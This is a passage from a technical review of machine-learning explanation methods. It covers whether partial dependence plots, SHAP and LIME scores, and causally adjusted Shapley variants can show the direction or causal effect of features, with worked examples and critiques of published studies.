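Only half of this theorem is right. A feature with a non-zero average is a direct cause, because otherwise the other features would screen it off from the target. But a direct cause can also have an average of zero. Suppose doctors assign a drug at random, and it raises blood pressure by 10 in women and lowers it by 10 in men. If half the patients are women, the average change is zero, although the drug affects everyone directly. The theorem's assumptions still hold, because the drug changes the distribution of blood pressure by spreading it out. The proof shows that the output changes for some cases, but it assumes without justification that these changes do not cancel.

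When a cause is hidden, a model can also respond to features that don't affect the outcome. If nobody recorded air pressure, a storm model would respond to the barometer reading. Cheng and colleagues accept such a proxy as a stand-in for the hidden cause, although the barometer has no effect on storms. The model would also respond to a suppressor, such as a record of how far the barometer reads too high, because it helps correct the reading. Cheng and colleagues suggest removing suppressors by testing whether features are independent of the target.

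In their simulations without hidden variables, the direct causes and the features with non-zero averages agreed almost completely. With six hidden direct causes that had no recorded cause or effect, agreement fell to around 70%. (The formula they print for agreement can never fall below 100%, so they presumably mean the share of direct causes found, which would not count false alarms.)

Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to meet the assumption about the model. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on simulated car-insurance records, and both were 98.6% accurate. In the logistic regression, the six entries with the largest average changes all belonged to direct causes of the cost. In the random forest, entries for accident severity, which is not a direct cause in the simulation, ranked fourth and fifth.

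### Plots that follow a causal graph

Loftus and colleagues let the other features respond to a change instead of holding them fixed. The analyst supplies a causal graph and structural equations for the features. For each case, the computer sets the feature under study to a new value, updates the features that depend on it, and feeds the altered case to the model. Averaging the predictions over cases gives a *total dependence plot*. In the blood pressure example, one more hour of exercise lowers weight by 4 kilograms, and the plot has the correct slope of −3.

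Loftus and colleagues also prove that, in this framework, an ordinary partial dependence plot with individual curves equals the plot they get by changing a feature and then resetting all its consequences to their recorded values. It therefore shows the feature's natural direct effect on the model's *output*. This requires no assumption about confounding, but they call the restriction to the model's output its most important limitation.

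Their main example concerns parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S, on arbitrary scales:

F := 2P³ + noise

S := F − P² + noise

When P rises from 0 to 1, funding rises by 2 and the direct effect subtracts 1, so the expected salary rises by 1. But a perfect model's partial dependence would fall by 1. The trained random forest's partial dependence rose only weakly, probably because income and funding are so closely correlated that the forest could not separate them. Plots of accumulated local effects and SHAP scores looked much like the partial dependence plot.

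They also found a reversal in measurements from human cells. A neural network predicted the level of one signalling protein from the levels of others, including an enzyme called PKA. As PKA increased, the predicted level fell on the partial dependence, accumulated local effects and SHAP plots, but rose on the total dependence plot, which used a published causal graph.

The new plots also mislead if the analyst supplies the wrong graph. Loftus and colleagues suggest drawing them for every graph under consideration and showing the range. In their 2023 version, a causal discovery algorithm applied to breast-cancer data could not determine the direction of the link between cell size and cell shape, so they tried the graphs consistent with its result. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* describes using a known graph to choose which features to adjust for, then drawing partial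 dependence or accumulated local effects plots with those features.

### One plot, several causal graphs

A partial dependence plot cannot show whether the conditions for interpreting it causally hold. Suppose weekly exercise and weight follow a joint normal distribution, with standard deviations of 1 hour and 5 kilograms. An equation in which each extra hour of exercise lowers weight by 4 kilograms then fits the data exactly as well as one in which each extra kilogram reduces exercise by 0.16 hours. The blood pressure model and its plot are the same in both cases.

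A hidden cause can also produce the same data. For example, stress might both keep people from exercising and raise their blood pressure, which would explain all of the apparent direct effect of exercise. Exercise would then affect blood pressure only through weight.

| How the data came about | Slope of partial dependence | Slope of total dependence, with the right arrow between exercise and weight | Effect of one more hour on blood pressure |
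|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise changes weight | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Weight changes exercise | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Exercise changes weight; stress explains the rest | −1 | −3 | −2 |

The total dependence plot is wrong in the last row because it is based on the model's output, and the model incorrectly treats the influence of stress as a direct effect of exercise.

A partial dependence plot can miss a feature's causal influence even when the features are uncorrelated. Zhao gives an example with two features, each a fair coin flip between 1 and −1, and a model whose output is simply X₂. If the features are causally unrelated, X₁ has no influence on the output. If instead X₂ := X₁ × C, where C is another such coin flip, the two features are still independent in the data, but changing X₁ flips X₂ and the output in every case. The partial dependence on X₁ is flat under both causal structures.

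*A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) states that observational data alone cannot verify or refute the back-door criterion. Zhao and Hastie base their examples on what they call subjective judgement about the causal structure, and they advise using the plots to suggest hypotheses for a randomized experiment or a carefully designed study.

Even randomizing exercise would not correct the plot if the analyst kept weight in the model. Suppose researchers assigned hours of exercise at random and weighed everyone at the end. If exercise changes weight as in the first row of the table, blood pressure would differ by 3 between groups assigned one hour more or less of exercise, but the partial dependence plot for exercise from a model trained on both exercise and weight would still have a slope of −1.

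## Whether a positive score means that raising the feature raises the outcome

In the bank's linear loan model, each extra unit of income adds 0.4 points to the output, but the applicant's income has a SHAP score of −4. The score is negative because she earns 40 and the average applicant earns 50, not because a higher income would count against her. In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP score is its coefficient times (its value minus its mean). When a feature's value is below average, its score is therefore negative if raising the feature raises the output, and positive if raising it lowers the output.

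If incomes are symmetric around the mean, half the applicants get a positive income score and half get a negative one, although a higher income would help all of them. In that case, the sign of a single score predicts the sign of the coefficient no better than a coin toss.

The usual wording makes this mistake easy to make. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) says that in SHAP "positive values increase the prediction, while negative values decrease it". This is correct in the sense that an income of 40 lowers the prediction compared with the average, but a reader could wrongly take it to mean that more income would lower the prediction further.

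In this model, dividing each score by the feature's distance from its mean solves the problem. The applicant's income gives −4/−10 = 0.4 and her debt gives −5/10 = −0.5, which are the coefficients. The division is impossible for a feature at its mean, because its score and its distance are both zero. It also fails for conditional SHAP, because the linear formula holds only for marginal SHAP, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out. Take the model x₁ − 3x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. For the case (1, 1), marginal SHAP gives x₁ a score of +1. Rozenfeld's formula for conditional SHAP gives it −0.6, because x₂ tends to be high when x₁ is high, and a high x₂ lowers the output.

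If a model is curved, the sign of a feature's SHAP score can depend on who else is in the data. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₂ = 4. The slope in x₂ is −2 × 4 = −8, so raising x₂ lowers the output. With independent features, the SHAP score of x₂ is the population average of X₂² minus this person's x₂², which is 16. If X₂ is uniform between 2 and 5, the average is 13 and the score is −3. If X₂ is uniform between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the score is +12, although the model, the person and the slope are the same.

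### Two models with the same scores

A more careful rule than reading the sign might do better, such as one that combines the scores with the averages. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that no such rule is reliable if the class of possible models is flexible enough. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

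- *Completeness:* the scores add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output, f(x) − E(f(X)).
- *Linearity:* if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Marginal SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a straight path from a reference input to the case being explained. When features are correlated, conditional SHAP can give a score to a feature the model ignores. It therefore lacks this kind of linearity, and the theorem does not apply to it directly.

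Suppose an analyst has a rule for deciding from the scores whether the output rises or falls as income increases from the applicant's present level. The rule's *specificity* is the chance that it answers "rises" when the output does rise, and its *sensitivity* is the chance that it answers "falls" when the output falls. Both are worst cases, meaning the lowest chance over all models of that kind. A perfect rule has a value of 1 for both. A coin toss has ½ for both, and a rule that always answers "rises" has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. The theorem is

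specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule based on the scores beats these two ways of ignoring them.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the data used to compute the average must lie outside the neighbourhood that interests the analyst. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a function made of two linear pieces outside it. Large enough piecewise linear neural networks, a common type, can do this, but linear models cannot, which is why dividing the score by the feature's distance from its mean works for them.

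The proof uses pairs of models like these two, whose only input is income. Half the applicants in the data have an income of 30 and half have an income of 80. The models' outputs follow straight lines between the values shown.

| Income | 30 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 50 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| Output of model B | 70 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 50 |

An applicant who earns 50 gets an output of 70 from both models. The average output is 60 in both, so by completeness her income score is +10 in both. A small raise would increase the output of model A and decrease the output of model B. A rule that uses only the scores must return "rises" with the same probability p for both models, so its specificity is at most p and its sensitivity is at most 1 − p.

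Changing the outputs at 30 and 80 can give her any other score. For example, if those outputs were 20 points higher, the average would be 80 and her score would be −10, with no change to either model between 45 and 55. The argument extends by linearity to models with more inputs. If the other features have no effect on the output, their scores are zero in both models, so the full lists of scores match.

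The theorem holds even if the analyst knows the applicant's income and the whole distribution of the data. It also holds for every case, whereas an earlier theorem by Fokkema and colleagues concerned cases near a point where the best direction of change switches.

A score of zero also does not show that a feature has no effect. A model can respond strongly to a feature near one case even when that feature's score is zero. *Null importance* (2026) makes the same point about Shapley values in general. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio for survival.

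The theorem limits what anyone can infer from attribution scores that satisfy its two conditions. SHAP satisfies both, so Sarpong and Commey misdescribe the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

### A class of models with one free number

A worst-case theorem might depend on models that nobody would use in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the very simple class f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the average of Xⁿ in the data is between ½ and 1, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs with a probability between 25% and 50%.

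For example, let n = 2, and let X average 0 and X² average 0.6. If a = 1, the output at x = 1 is 0 and the average output is 0.6, so the score is −0.6, but the slope is 2 − 1 = +1. The signs disagree whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

This result needs a condition that the main text omits, such as an average of zero for X. If X were about 0.775 for everyone in the data, X² would still average 0.6, but the signs would disagree only about 2% of the time. This is because the score would compare the case with a nearby point, and over a short distance that comparison is nearly the same as the slope.

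### Experiments with trained networks

Training on real data might favour models whose scores are more informative than the theorem suggests. Bilodeau and colleagues say their theory does not exclude this, so they tested it on eight standard datasets. Five are tables covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and abalone age. The other three contain small images.

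For each dataset they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and picked 20 test cases. They then tested each numerical feature, or a sample of ten pixels for images, as follows.

1. Make 20 copies of the case in which the feature varies by up to 10% of its range in either direction.
2. Run the network on the copies. If the average output is higher for the raised values than for the lowered ones, the correct answer is "rises".
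3. Answer "rises" if the feature's attribution score is above a threshold, and compare this with the correct answer.
4. Repeat with 40 thresholds to trace the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

In a second task, they used the size of the score to judge whether the network was unusually responsive to the feature.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Three local methods did much better on some of the tables: LIME, the gradient (the model's slope at the case) and SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes at nearby points. But these three also failed in many cases, and on images every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were simple enough for a slope to describe them well over the whole neighbourhood. They also prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient always shows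 whether a model responds to a feature.

Even a linear model would have produced the SHAP results on the direction task, since with symmetric features a SHAP score is equally likely to exceed any threshold whether the coefficient is 0.4 or −0.4. The test did not divide each score by the feature's distance from its mean, which would have given the right direction every time for a linear model. The experiment is therefore good evidence against reading direction from the sign or size of a score, but it does not show how closely the trained networks resemble models A and B.

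### How the score moves with the feature

A SHAP score is a comparison with the average prediction. It is correct as a comparison, but SHAP was never meant to estimate slopes, so someone who wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature needs another method.

Changing the comparison helps a little. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) computes Shapley values for pairs of homes, so each score measures how much a feature contributes to the difference between the model's valuations of the two homes. On home-price data, these scores had the expected sign for floor area, building grade and traffic noise more often than scores from the other methods tested. The expected signs were assumptions about the housing market, such as that traffic noise lowers prices.

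An analyst can also compare a feature's scores at different values. If the applicant's income rose from 40 to 45, its score would rise from −4 to −2. Both scores are negative, but the increase shows that higher income raises the model's output. Careful readers check a beeswarm or dependence plot to see whether higher values of a feature go with higher scores. Such a plot would distinguish model A from model B, because with a single feature the scores equal the model's output minus a constant.

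Interactions can make even this method give the wrong direction. Suppose a model predicts a patient's recovery as x₁(1 + x₂), where x₁ is the dose of a drug and x₂ is a genetic marker, both independent and measured from their means. For a patient with x₂ = −1.5, the slope in the dose is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so more of the drug makes the prediction worse. SHAP gives the dose a score of

½ × [ x₁ + x₁(1 + x₂) ] = x₁(1 + x₂/2)

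This rises by 0.25 for each extra unit of dose. Half of the score comes from the drug's effect on the average patient, whom it helps, and that half outweighs the harm to this patient.

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, tested how often changes in a score match changes in the real outcome. In a revised version of the paper, they simulated 81 datasets, each with 5,000 cases and a yes-or-no outcome. The datasets had 10, 20 or 30 features and differed in the number of squared terms, the number of interactions and the correlation between one pair of features. For each dataset, they searched several families of models for the most accurate one and explained it with SHAP and LIME.

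*Direction alignment* measures whether a feature's SHAP score moves in the same direction as the outcome in the true equation when that feature is changed for one case and the others are held fixed. For LIME, the direction is the sign of the coefficient times the change. Where the true outcome barely moves, the explanation only has to barely move too. *Strength alignment* is the rank correlation between two orderings of the features by importance, one computed from the trained model and one from the true equation. The reported figures are averages over the five features with the largest explanation values, which are probably among the easier ones to get right.

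Both methods did well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME. But on the worst datasets, LIME's direction alignment fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. SHAP was more reliable on direction than on strength, and its worst strength values were also about 0.5.

This result looks more favourable to SHAP than the finding of Bilodeau and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. Wang and colleagues tracked the change in a score, which does not depend on where zero lies, while Bilodeau and colleagues used a single score.

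More accurate models had better explanations. When Wang and colleagues trained further models with accuracies between 70% and 90%, each 5-point gain in accuracy was associated with a 0.104 gain in SHAP's direction alignment, or about 0.3 from the lowest accuracy band to the highest. Correlation between features, squared terms and interactions were each associated with worse alignment, while the number of features made almost no difference. At the highest correlation setting, the two correlated features were identical, so no one could tell from any amount of data which of them mattered.

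However, high accuracy was not enough, because similarly accurate models can use different features. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues compared ten models with accuracies within three percentage points of each other. In one dataset with 20 features, SHAP ranked the same feature first for one model and eleventh for another.

They propose using this disagreement as a warning. Across datasets, agreement between the models' SHAP rankings correlated at 0.79 with strength alignment but only 0.33 with direction alignment, so the check is useful for rankings but much weaker for signs.

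It is unclear whether averaging the explanations of the ten models also helps. The paper's main text reports that averaging improved SHAP's direction alignment, but the appendix reports that it made alignment significantly worse.

These simulations are an easier test than most real data. Each feature affects the outcome only through the equation the researchers wrote, and there are no hidden causes, so the true direction is causal. A confounder can produce wrong signs even when the model and the explanation are both accurate, as it did for discounts in the subscriber example.

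A feature can also have a high average SHAP importance without having a single direction. If both low and high body temperatures raise a patient's predicted risk, temperature will rank high in a SHAP chart, but a doctor cannot tell whether raising it is good or bad without knowing the patient's current temperature. *φ-Table* (2025) therefore reports a coefficient and an interval beside each feature's SHAP importance. In its examples on real data, some highly ranked features had clear coefficients, while others had weak or unstable ones.

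### When LIME's coefficients are slopes

LIME seems better suited to showing direction, because it fits a line near the case and reports the line's coefficients. Wang and colleagues prove that if the model is linear, LIME's coefficients approach the model's own as the number of artificial cases grows. They assume that the features are independent and normally distributed, and that LIME samples around the case and does not sort numerical features into ranges.

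The number of artificial cases matters because LIME uses *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. With one feature whose true coefficient is β, their formula becomes

LIME's coefficient = β × A / (A + 1)

where A is the sum of the squared feature values, each multiplied by its case's weight. If A is 1, LIME reports half the true coefficient. If A is 1,000, it reports 99.9% of it. A narrow kernel gives most artificial cases almost no weight and so makes A small. The penalty can hide an effect in this way, but with one feature it cannot reverse the sign.

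Sorting features into ranges can reverse the sign of a LIME score. By default, the standard LIME software divides each numerical feature into ranges and fits a linear model to yes-or-no inputs. Each input records whether an artificial case falls in the same range as the real one, so the coefficient compares cases inside that range with cases outside it.

Suppose incomes are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The applicant's income of 40 is in the lowest quarter, which ends at about 43. Incomes in that quarter average 37.3, and the rest average 54.2. With the bank's coefficient of 0.4, LIME's coefficient for her income is about 0.4 × (37.3 − 54.2) = −6.8. The negative sign is correct, because an income below 43 lowers the output. But someone who reads −6.8 as a slope will wrongly conclude that raising her income lowers the output, just as with SHAP's −4.

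Bilodeau and colleagues fitted LIME to values sampled close to each case, so its coefficients estimated local slopes. This may explain part of its advantage over SHAP on tabular data. When a model is curved, a local slope is valid only near the case. A LIME coefficient of +2 for a patient's temperature would not justify raising it by five degrees.

### How researchers read the scores

Mistakes about direction would matter little if people used the scores only to inspect models. Wang and colleagues checked whether they do by reviewing 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. They searched a journal database and an archive of working papers, covering 2017 to January 2026, and stopped once they had 150 papers. They then found 56 papers in leading journals and removed the duplicates.

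| What the papers did | Share of 181 papers |
|---|---|
| Used SHAP | 94% |
| Used LIME | 13% |
| Interpreted the strength of features | 97.8% |
| Interpreted the direction of features | 75.4% |
| Drew conclusions about the real outcome from the scores | 42.5% |

The share of papers that drew conclusions about the real outcome was much lower in leading journals, at 16.1%. Stricter reviewers or more cautious researchers may explain the difference.

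Wang and colleagues cite three studies that used or recommended SHAP. One used it to learn which smartphone features customers prefer. Another used it to find what satisfies hotel guests and advised managers based on the results. The third, a study of financial markets, recommends machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

Wang and colleagues included a paper in the 42.5% if it made any statement about the real outcome, even that a feature "is associated with" it, unless the paper limited its interpretation to the model. The 42.5% is therefore not the share of papers that made causal claims. An accurate model's scores can be reasonable evidence of an association, so some of these papers may have drawn correct conclusions.

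The count also depends on judgement. People classified the papers first, a language model (GPT-5.2) did so separately, and the researchers re-examined the disagreements. To count a paper as misuse, they required the language model to quote both a claim about the outcome and a recommendation based on the scores, which should make the figure conservative. (They also required a severity of 4, but the scale in their printed instructions stops at 3.)

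Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods. In one of their examples, researchers used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive, then estimated the effects with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose.

Using a second attribution method does not adequately test whether raising a feature raises the outcome. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Even if two methods agreed fully, they would not establish the direction of the effect, since SHAP and the default version of LIME both give the applicant's income a negative score.

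### Changing the input and running the model again

A clerk at the bank can find the direction without attribution scores by changing the income from 40 to 45 and comparing the program's outputs. This takes two runs and works for any program, including models A and B and the drug model. If the output might change direction at higher incomes, the clerk can try more values.

Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs are enough to detect whether a model uses a feature at all. They assume a limit L on how steep the model can be. The test picks n values at random within a distance δ of the case and reports that the model uses the feature if it finds a response. If the model ignores the feature, the test never reports that it is used. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, the chance of detecting this is

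1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L = 1 and the analyst wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when the feature varies by up to 0.05, then 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4. Five runs detect the change with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is practical for most models, but testing hundreds of features at once would take too many runs. Some methods need fewer runs, but Bilodeau and colleagues write that it is unclear for which tasks those methods provably work.

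Running the model repeatedly with different values of a single feature takes little compute, and it shows whether raising that feature raises or lowers the model's output more reliably than SHAP does. Kernel SHAP has to run the model many times anyway, and it then averages the outputs into scores that may make it impossible to recover the direction.

But the runs show only how the model's output responds. No matter how many times the company with the renewal model tested a larger discount for a customer, the predicted chance of renewal would usually fall, even though discounts actually make renewal more likely.

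## Shapley values computed with a causal graph

Changing one input and rerunning the model shows how the output responds when every other input stays fixed. In reality, one change often leads to others, as when an applicant uses a raise to pay off debt. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several versions of SHAP that account for these effects. Almost all require the analyst to supply a causal graph, or part of one.

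The Shapley formula is built from a payoff v(S), a set of orders in which players join, and the players themselves. Each new version changes at least one of these. Some of them thereby lose one of the four axioms that single out the Shapley values once the payoff is given:

- *Efficiency:* the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- *Linearity:* if a payoff is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.
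- *Nullity:* a feature that adds nothing to any set scores zero.
- *Symmetry:* two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.

### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop the symmetry requirement. If one feature completely determines another, symmetry splits the credit equally between them, although an analyst may want to give it all to the cause. Asymmetric Shapley values keep the payoff of conditional SHAP but average only over the feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. Partial causal knowledge is enough, so an analyst who knows only that age comes before education can average over every order that puts age before education.

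*Causal Shapley Values* keeps all the orders and all four axioms, and changes the payoff to

v(S) = E( f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) )

Janzing and colleagues intervened on the model's input fields, which do not affect one another. Here the intervention is on the actual features, so any feature outside S that depends on those in S also changes. The analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and decides for each group whether a hidden common cause or mutual influence produced the correlations within it. Users of the software package *shapr* (2025) supply the same information.

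The methods are easy to compare on the model f = x₂, which does not use its other input, x₁. Suppose X₁ causes X₂ through X₂ := X₁ + noise, and both variables have mean 0, so the average prediction is 0. In the case to be explained, x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the prediction is 1.

| Features kept | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff | Causal payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
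| X₂ only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal SHAP, X₁ adds nothing in either order, so the scores for (X₁, X₂) are (0, 1). Under causal Shapley, each feature adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which gives (½, ½). Asymmetric Shapley allows only the order with X₁ first, so the scores are (1, 0).

If X₁ and the noise are normal with variance 1, the same joint distribution also arises with the arrow reversed, where X₂ is normal with variance 2 and X₁ := ½X₂ + noise, with a noise variance of ½. Setting X₁ then no longer changes X₂, so the causal payoff for X₁ alone drops from 1 to 0 and the causal scores become (0, 1). Asymmetric Shapley must now put X₂ first, and its scores are also (0, 1). Conditional SHAP gives (½, ½) for both graphs.

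The two calculations use the same model, data and case, and differ only in the arrow the analyst drew. The analyst has to supply the direction of the arrow, because these methods don't infer it. If two analysts disagree about whether X₁ affects X₂, each will get scores that fit their own view, so neither can use the scores to persuade the other.

The two methods also disagree when X₁ and X₂ have a hidden common cause. Causal Shapley gives (0, 1), because setting X₁ does not change X₂. Asymmetric Shapley gives the conditional scores, (½, ½), because the two features have no causal order, and so it credits X₁ with an influence it does not have.

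### Bicycles, incomes and brain waves

*Causal Shapley Values* applies the methods to a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the long-term trend, the season and the weather. The main arrow in the causal graph runs from season to temperature, which is clearly the correct direction. The temperature was about 13°C on both a day in October 2012 and one in December, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, respectively. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, although 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric Shapley gave most of the credit to the season, and causal Shapley divided it between season and temperature.

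*Causal Shapley Values* prefers to divide the credit here, but its reasons come from psychological theories about how people explain events. It acknowledges that people may prefer to credit the root cause when events follow one another in time, and it leaves this question, which the bicycle data cannot answer, to future user studies.

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary SHAP score but the largest asymmetric score, about 3% of the model's accuracy, because the asymmetric score also credited sex for its association with marital status, occupation and working hours. That credit measures an indirect effect of sex only if nothing else, such as the survey's sampling method, links sex to those features.

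Frye and colleagues also use the reverse order, placing effects before causes, to look for discrimination. They simulated college admissions in which 62% of men and 38% of women got in, only because most women applied to the more competitive department. (The formula they print favours women, so it probably contains an error.) In a second, unfair simulation, men also received more unrecorded referrals. When department came before gender, gender scored about zero in the fair simulation and clearly above zero in the unfair one. Ordinary SHAP gave gender a nonzero score in both.

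The test depends on the graph. If ambition affected both the choice of department and the chance of admission, department would be a collider between gender and ambition. Placing department first would then associate gender with ambition, and gender could get a score even if nobody discriminated.

In their last experiment, Frye and colleagues used a network that detected epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. When they ordered the steps by time, the scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. Each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of a longer seizure, as they point out, so the early steps are no more informative than the late ones. The early steps get the credit because they come first, and reversing the order would presumably have shifted the credit to the last steps.

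Asymmetric scores can also jump when the analyst adds an arrow with zero effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two independent coin flips differ and 0 if they match. When the output is 1, each flip gets ¼, the average of the 0 it adds if it comes first and the ½ it adds if it comes second. If the analyst draws an arrow from the first flip to the second, although the flips are still independent, causal Shapley scores stay at ¼ each, but asymmetric scores become 0 and ½ because only one order remains.

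### Scores for arrows

Asymmetric Shapley ignores the direct influence of X₂ in the example, and causal Shapley lowers the score of X₁ because X₂ is also in the graph. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, avoid both problems by scoring arrows instead of features. Each arrow passes a value from one node to the next. Until the method switches an arrow on, it passes the value from a reference case. The method then works as follows:

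1. Follow a path of arrows from a starting node to the output, switching on each arrow along the way.
2. Credit the resulting change in the output to every arrow on that path.
3. Repeat for the remaining paths, and average over the possible orders.

In the example, the arrows X₁ → X₂ and X₂ → output each get a score of 1. Their scores add up to 2, although the prediction is 1, because the same influence passes through both arrows. Efficiency holds instead for every cut that separates the starting nodes from the output, and an arrow that belongs to several cuts must have the same score in each. Linearity and nullity also hold. The analyst must supply the complete graph and a function that computes each feature from its causes.

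Wang, Wiens and Lundberg tested the method on linear models for which they could calculate each feature's direct and indirect influence on the output. On health data from 9,932 people, the average errors were:

| Method | Error for direct influence | Error for indirect influence |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 |

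They computed the correct answers from the same graph they gave to the method, so the zeros confirm the arithmetic but not the graph. They describe their graph as an oversimplification for illustration.

For one person in the same data, the methods disagreed even on the sign of the score for age. In a model of mortality risk, being 40 scored 0.1 under marginal SHAP, compared with a reference person aged 35, and 0.16 under asymmetric Shapley, which includes the influence of age on blood pressure. Under conditional SHAP it scored −0.26, as if age protected people. The person's magnesium level suggested someone older than 40, so learning the true age lowered the predicted risk.

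Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, also treat arrows as players, but want a single score per feature. In their method, DAG-SHAP, the payoff for a set of arrows S is the expected output when the arrows in S carry values from the case being explained and the rest carry values drawn from the data. An arrow into a feature must join S before the arrows out of that feature. Each arrow is credited only with the change in payoff when it joins, and a feature's score is the sum of the credits for its outgoing arrows. These scores satisfy efficiency, but because the order is restricted, they do not satisfy symmetry between features. The analyst must know the whole graph.

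In Shapley Flow, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg gave every feature its own noise node. An arrow from X₂'s noise node carries the part of X₂ that does not come from X₁. Sun and colleagues object that Shapley Flow loses this part, but that is true only if the analyst leaves it out of the graph.

To show DAG-SHAP's advantage over causal Shapley, Sun and colleagues let X₁ be uniform between 0 and 1, let X₂ be X₁ plus another number drawn the same way, and make the output the larger of the two. When X₁ is 1 and X₂ is 2, causal Shapley gives ¾ to X₁ and 1¼ to X₂, while DAG-SHAP gives 1½ to X₁ and ½ to X₂. They consider the DAG-SHAP scores more reasonable because X₁ also contributes to X₂. However, they measure these scores from an output of 0, while elsewhere in the paper they use the average output as the baseline, which is 1 here. Measured from that average, DAG-SHAP gives ½ to each feature. Asymmetric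 Shapley gives exactly the same scores as DAG-SHAP, so the example does not show a need for the new method.

### Scores for the target

All the methods so far explain the model's output. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, replace the output with the target itself:

v(S) = E( Y | do(X_S = x_S) )

The resulting *do-Shapley values* satisfy all four axioms and divide the real-world effect of the features on the outcome among those features. If the target in the example is X₂ plus noise, the scores equal those of causal Shapley, because f is then the true equation for the target. The two generally differ when the model has learned a non-causal association.

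This is the only new payoff that measures what people usually want from a causal explanation, but it also has the most demanding requirements. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes a known graph. The graph may include hidden common causes, provided that every payoff is *identifiable*, meaning that the analyst can calculate it from the graph and non-experimental data. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) shows that checking the payoffs of single features is enough to establish this for all of them.

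When the target causes the features, do-Shapley gives every feature zero. In the breakfast example, neither glucose nor carbohydrates affect whether a patient has diabetes, so zero correctly describes their causal effect. But it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know which measurements support the diagnosis. For the patient with high glucose and a small breakfast, causal Shapley would still credit breakfast with 3.2 points of log-odds, half of its marginal SHAP score, even though breakfast has no effect on the disease.

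Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley, short for causal context Shapley, for such cases. In place of the usual difference between two payoffs, it averages

E( Y | Xⱼ, do(S) ) − E( Y | do(S) )

The method observes the feature it is scoring and intervenes on the others, which serve as context. Glucose therefore keeps its association with diabetes. Breakfast carbohydrates get a score of zero because setting the glucose level does not create an association between them and diabetes, as observing it would.

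Because cc-Shapley treats features unequally, it satisfies neither symmetry nor efficiency. In the two-variable example where the target is X₂ plus noise, it gives (½, ½) if X₁ causes X₂. If X₂ causes X₁, it gives (½, 1), which adds up to 1½ although the expected target is only 1 above its mean. X₁ gets ½ in that graph even though changing it would affect nothing. A cc-Shapley score therefore measures association with collider bias removed, not the effect of a feature.

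Martin and Haufe tested this on 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features each. They compared one feature's coefficient alone and in the context of a second feature. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient greatly, but intervening on it left the coefficient unchanged. In a simulation in which a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, ordinary Shapley values made a high index look protective, while cc-Shapley gave the effect the right sign.

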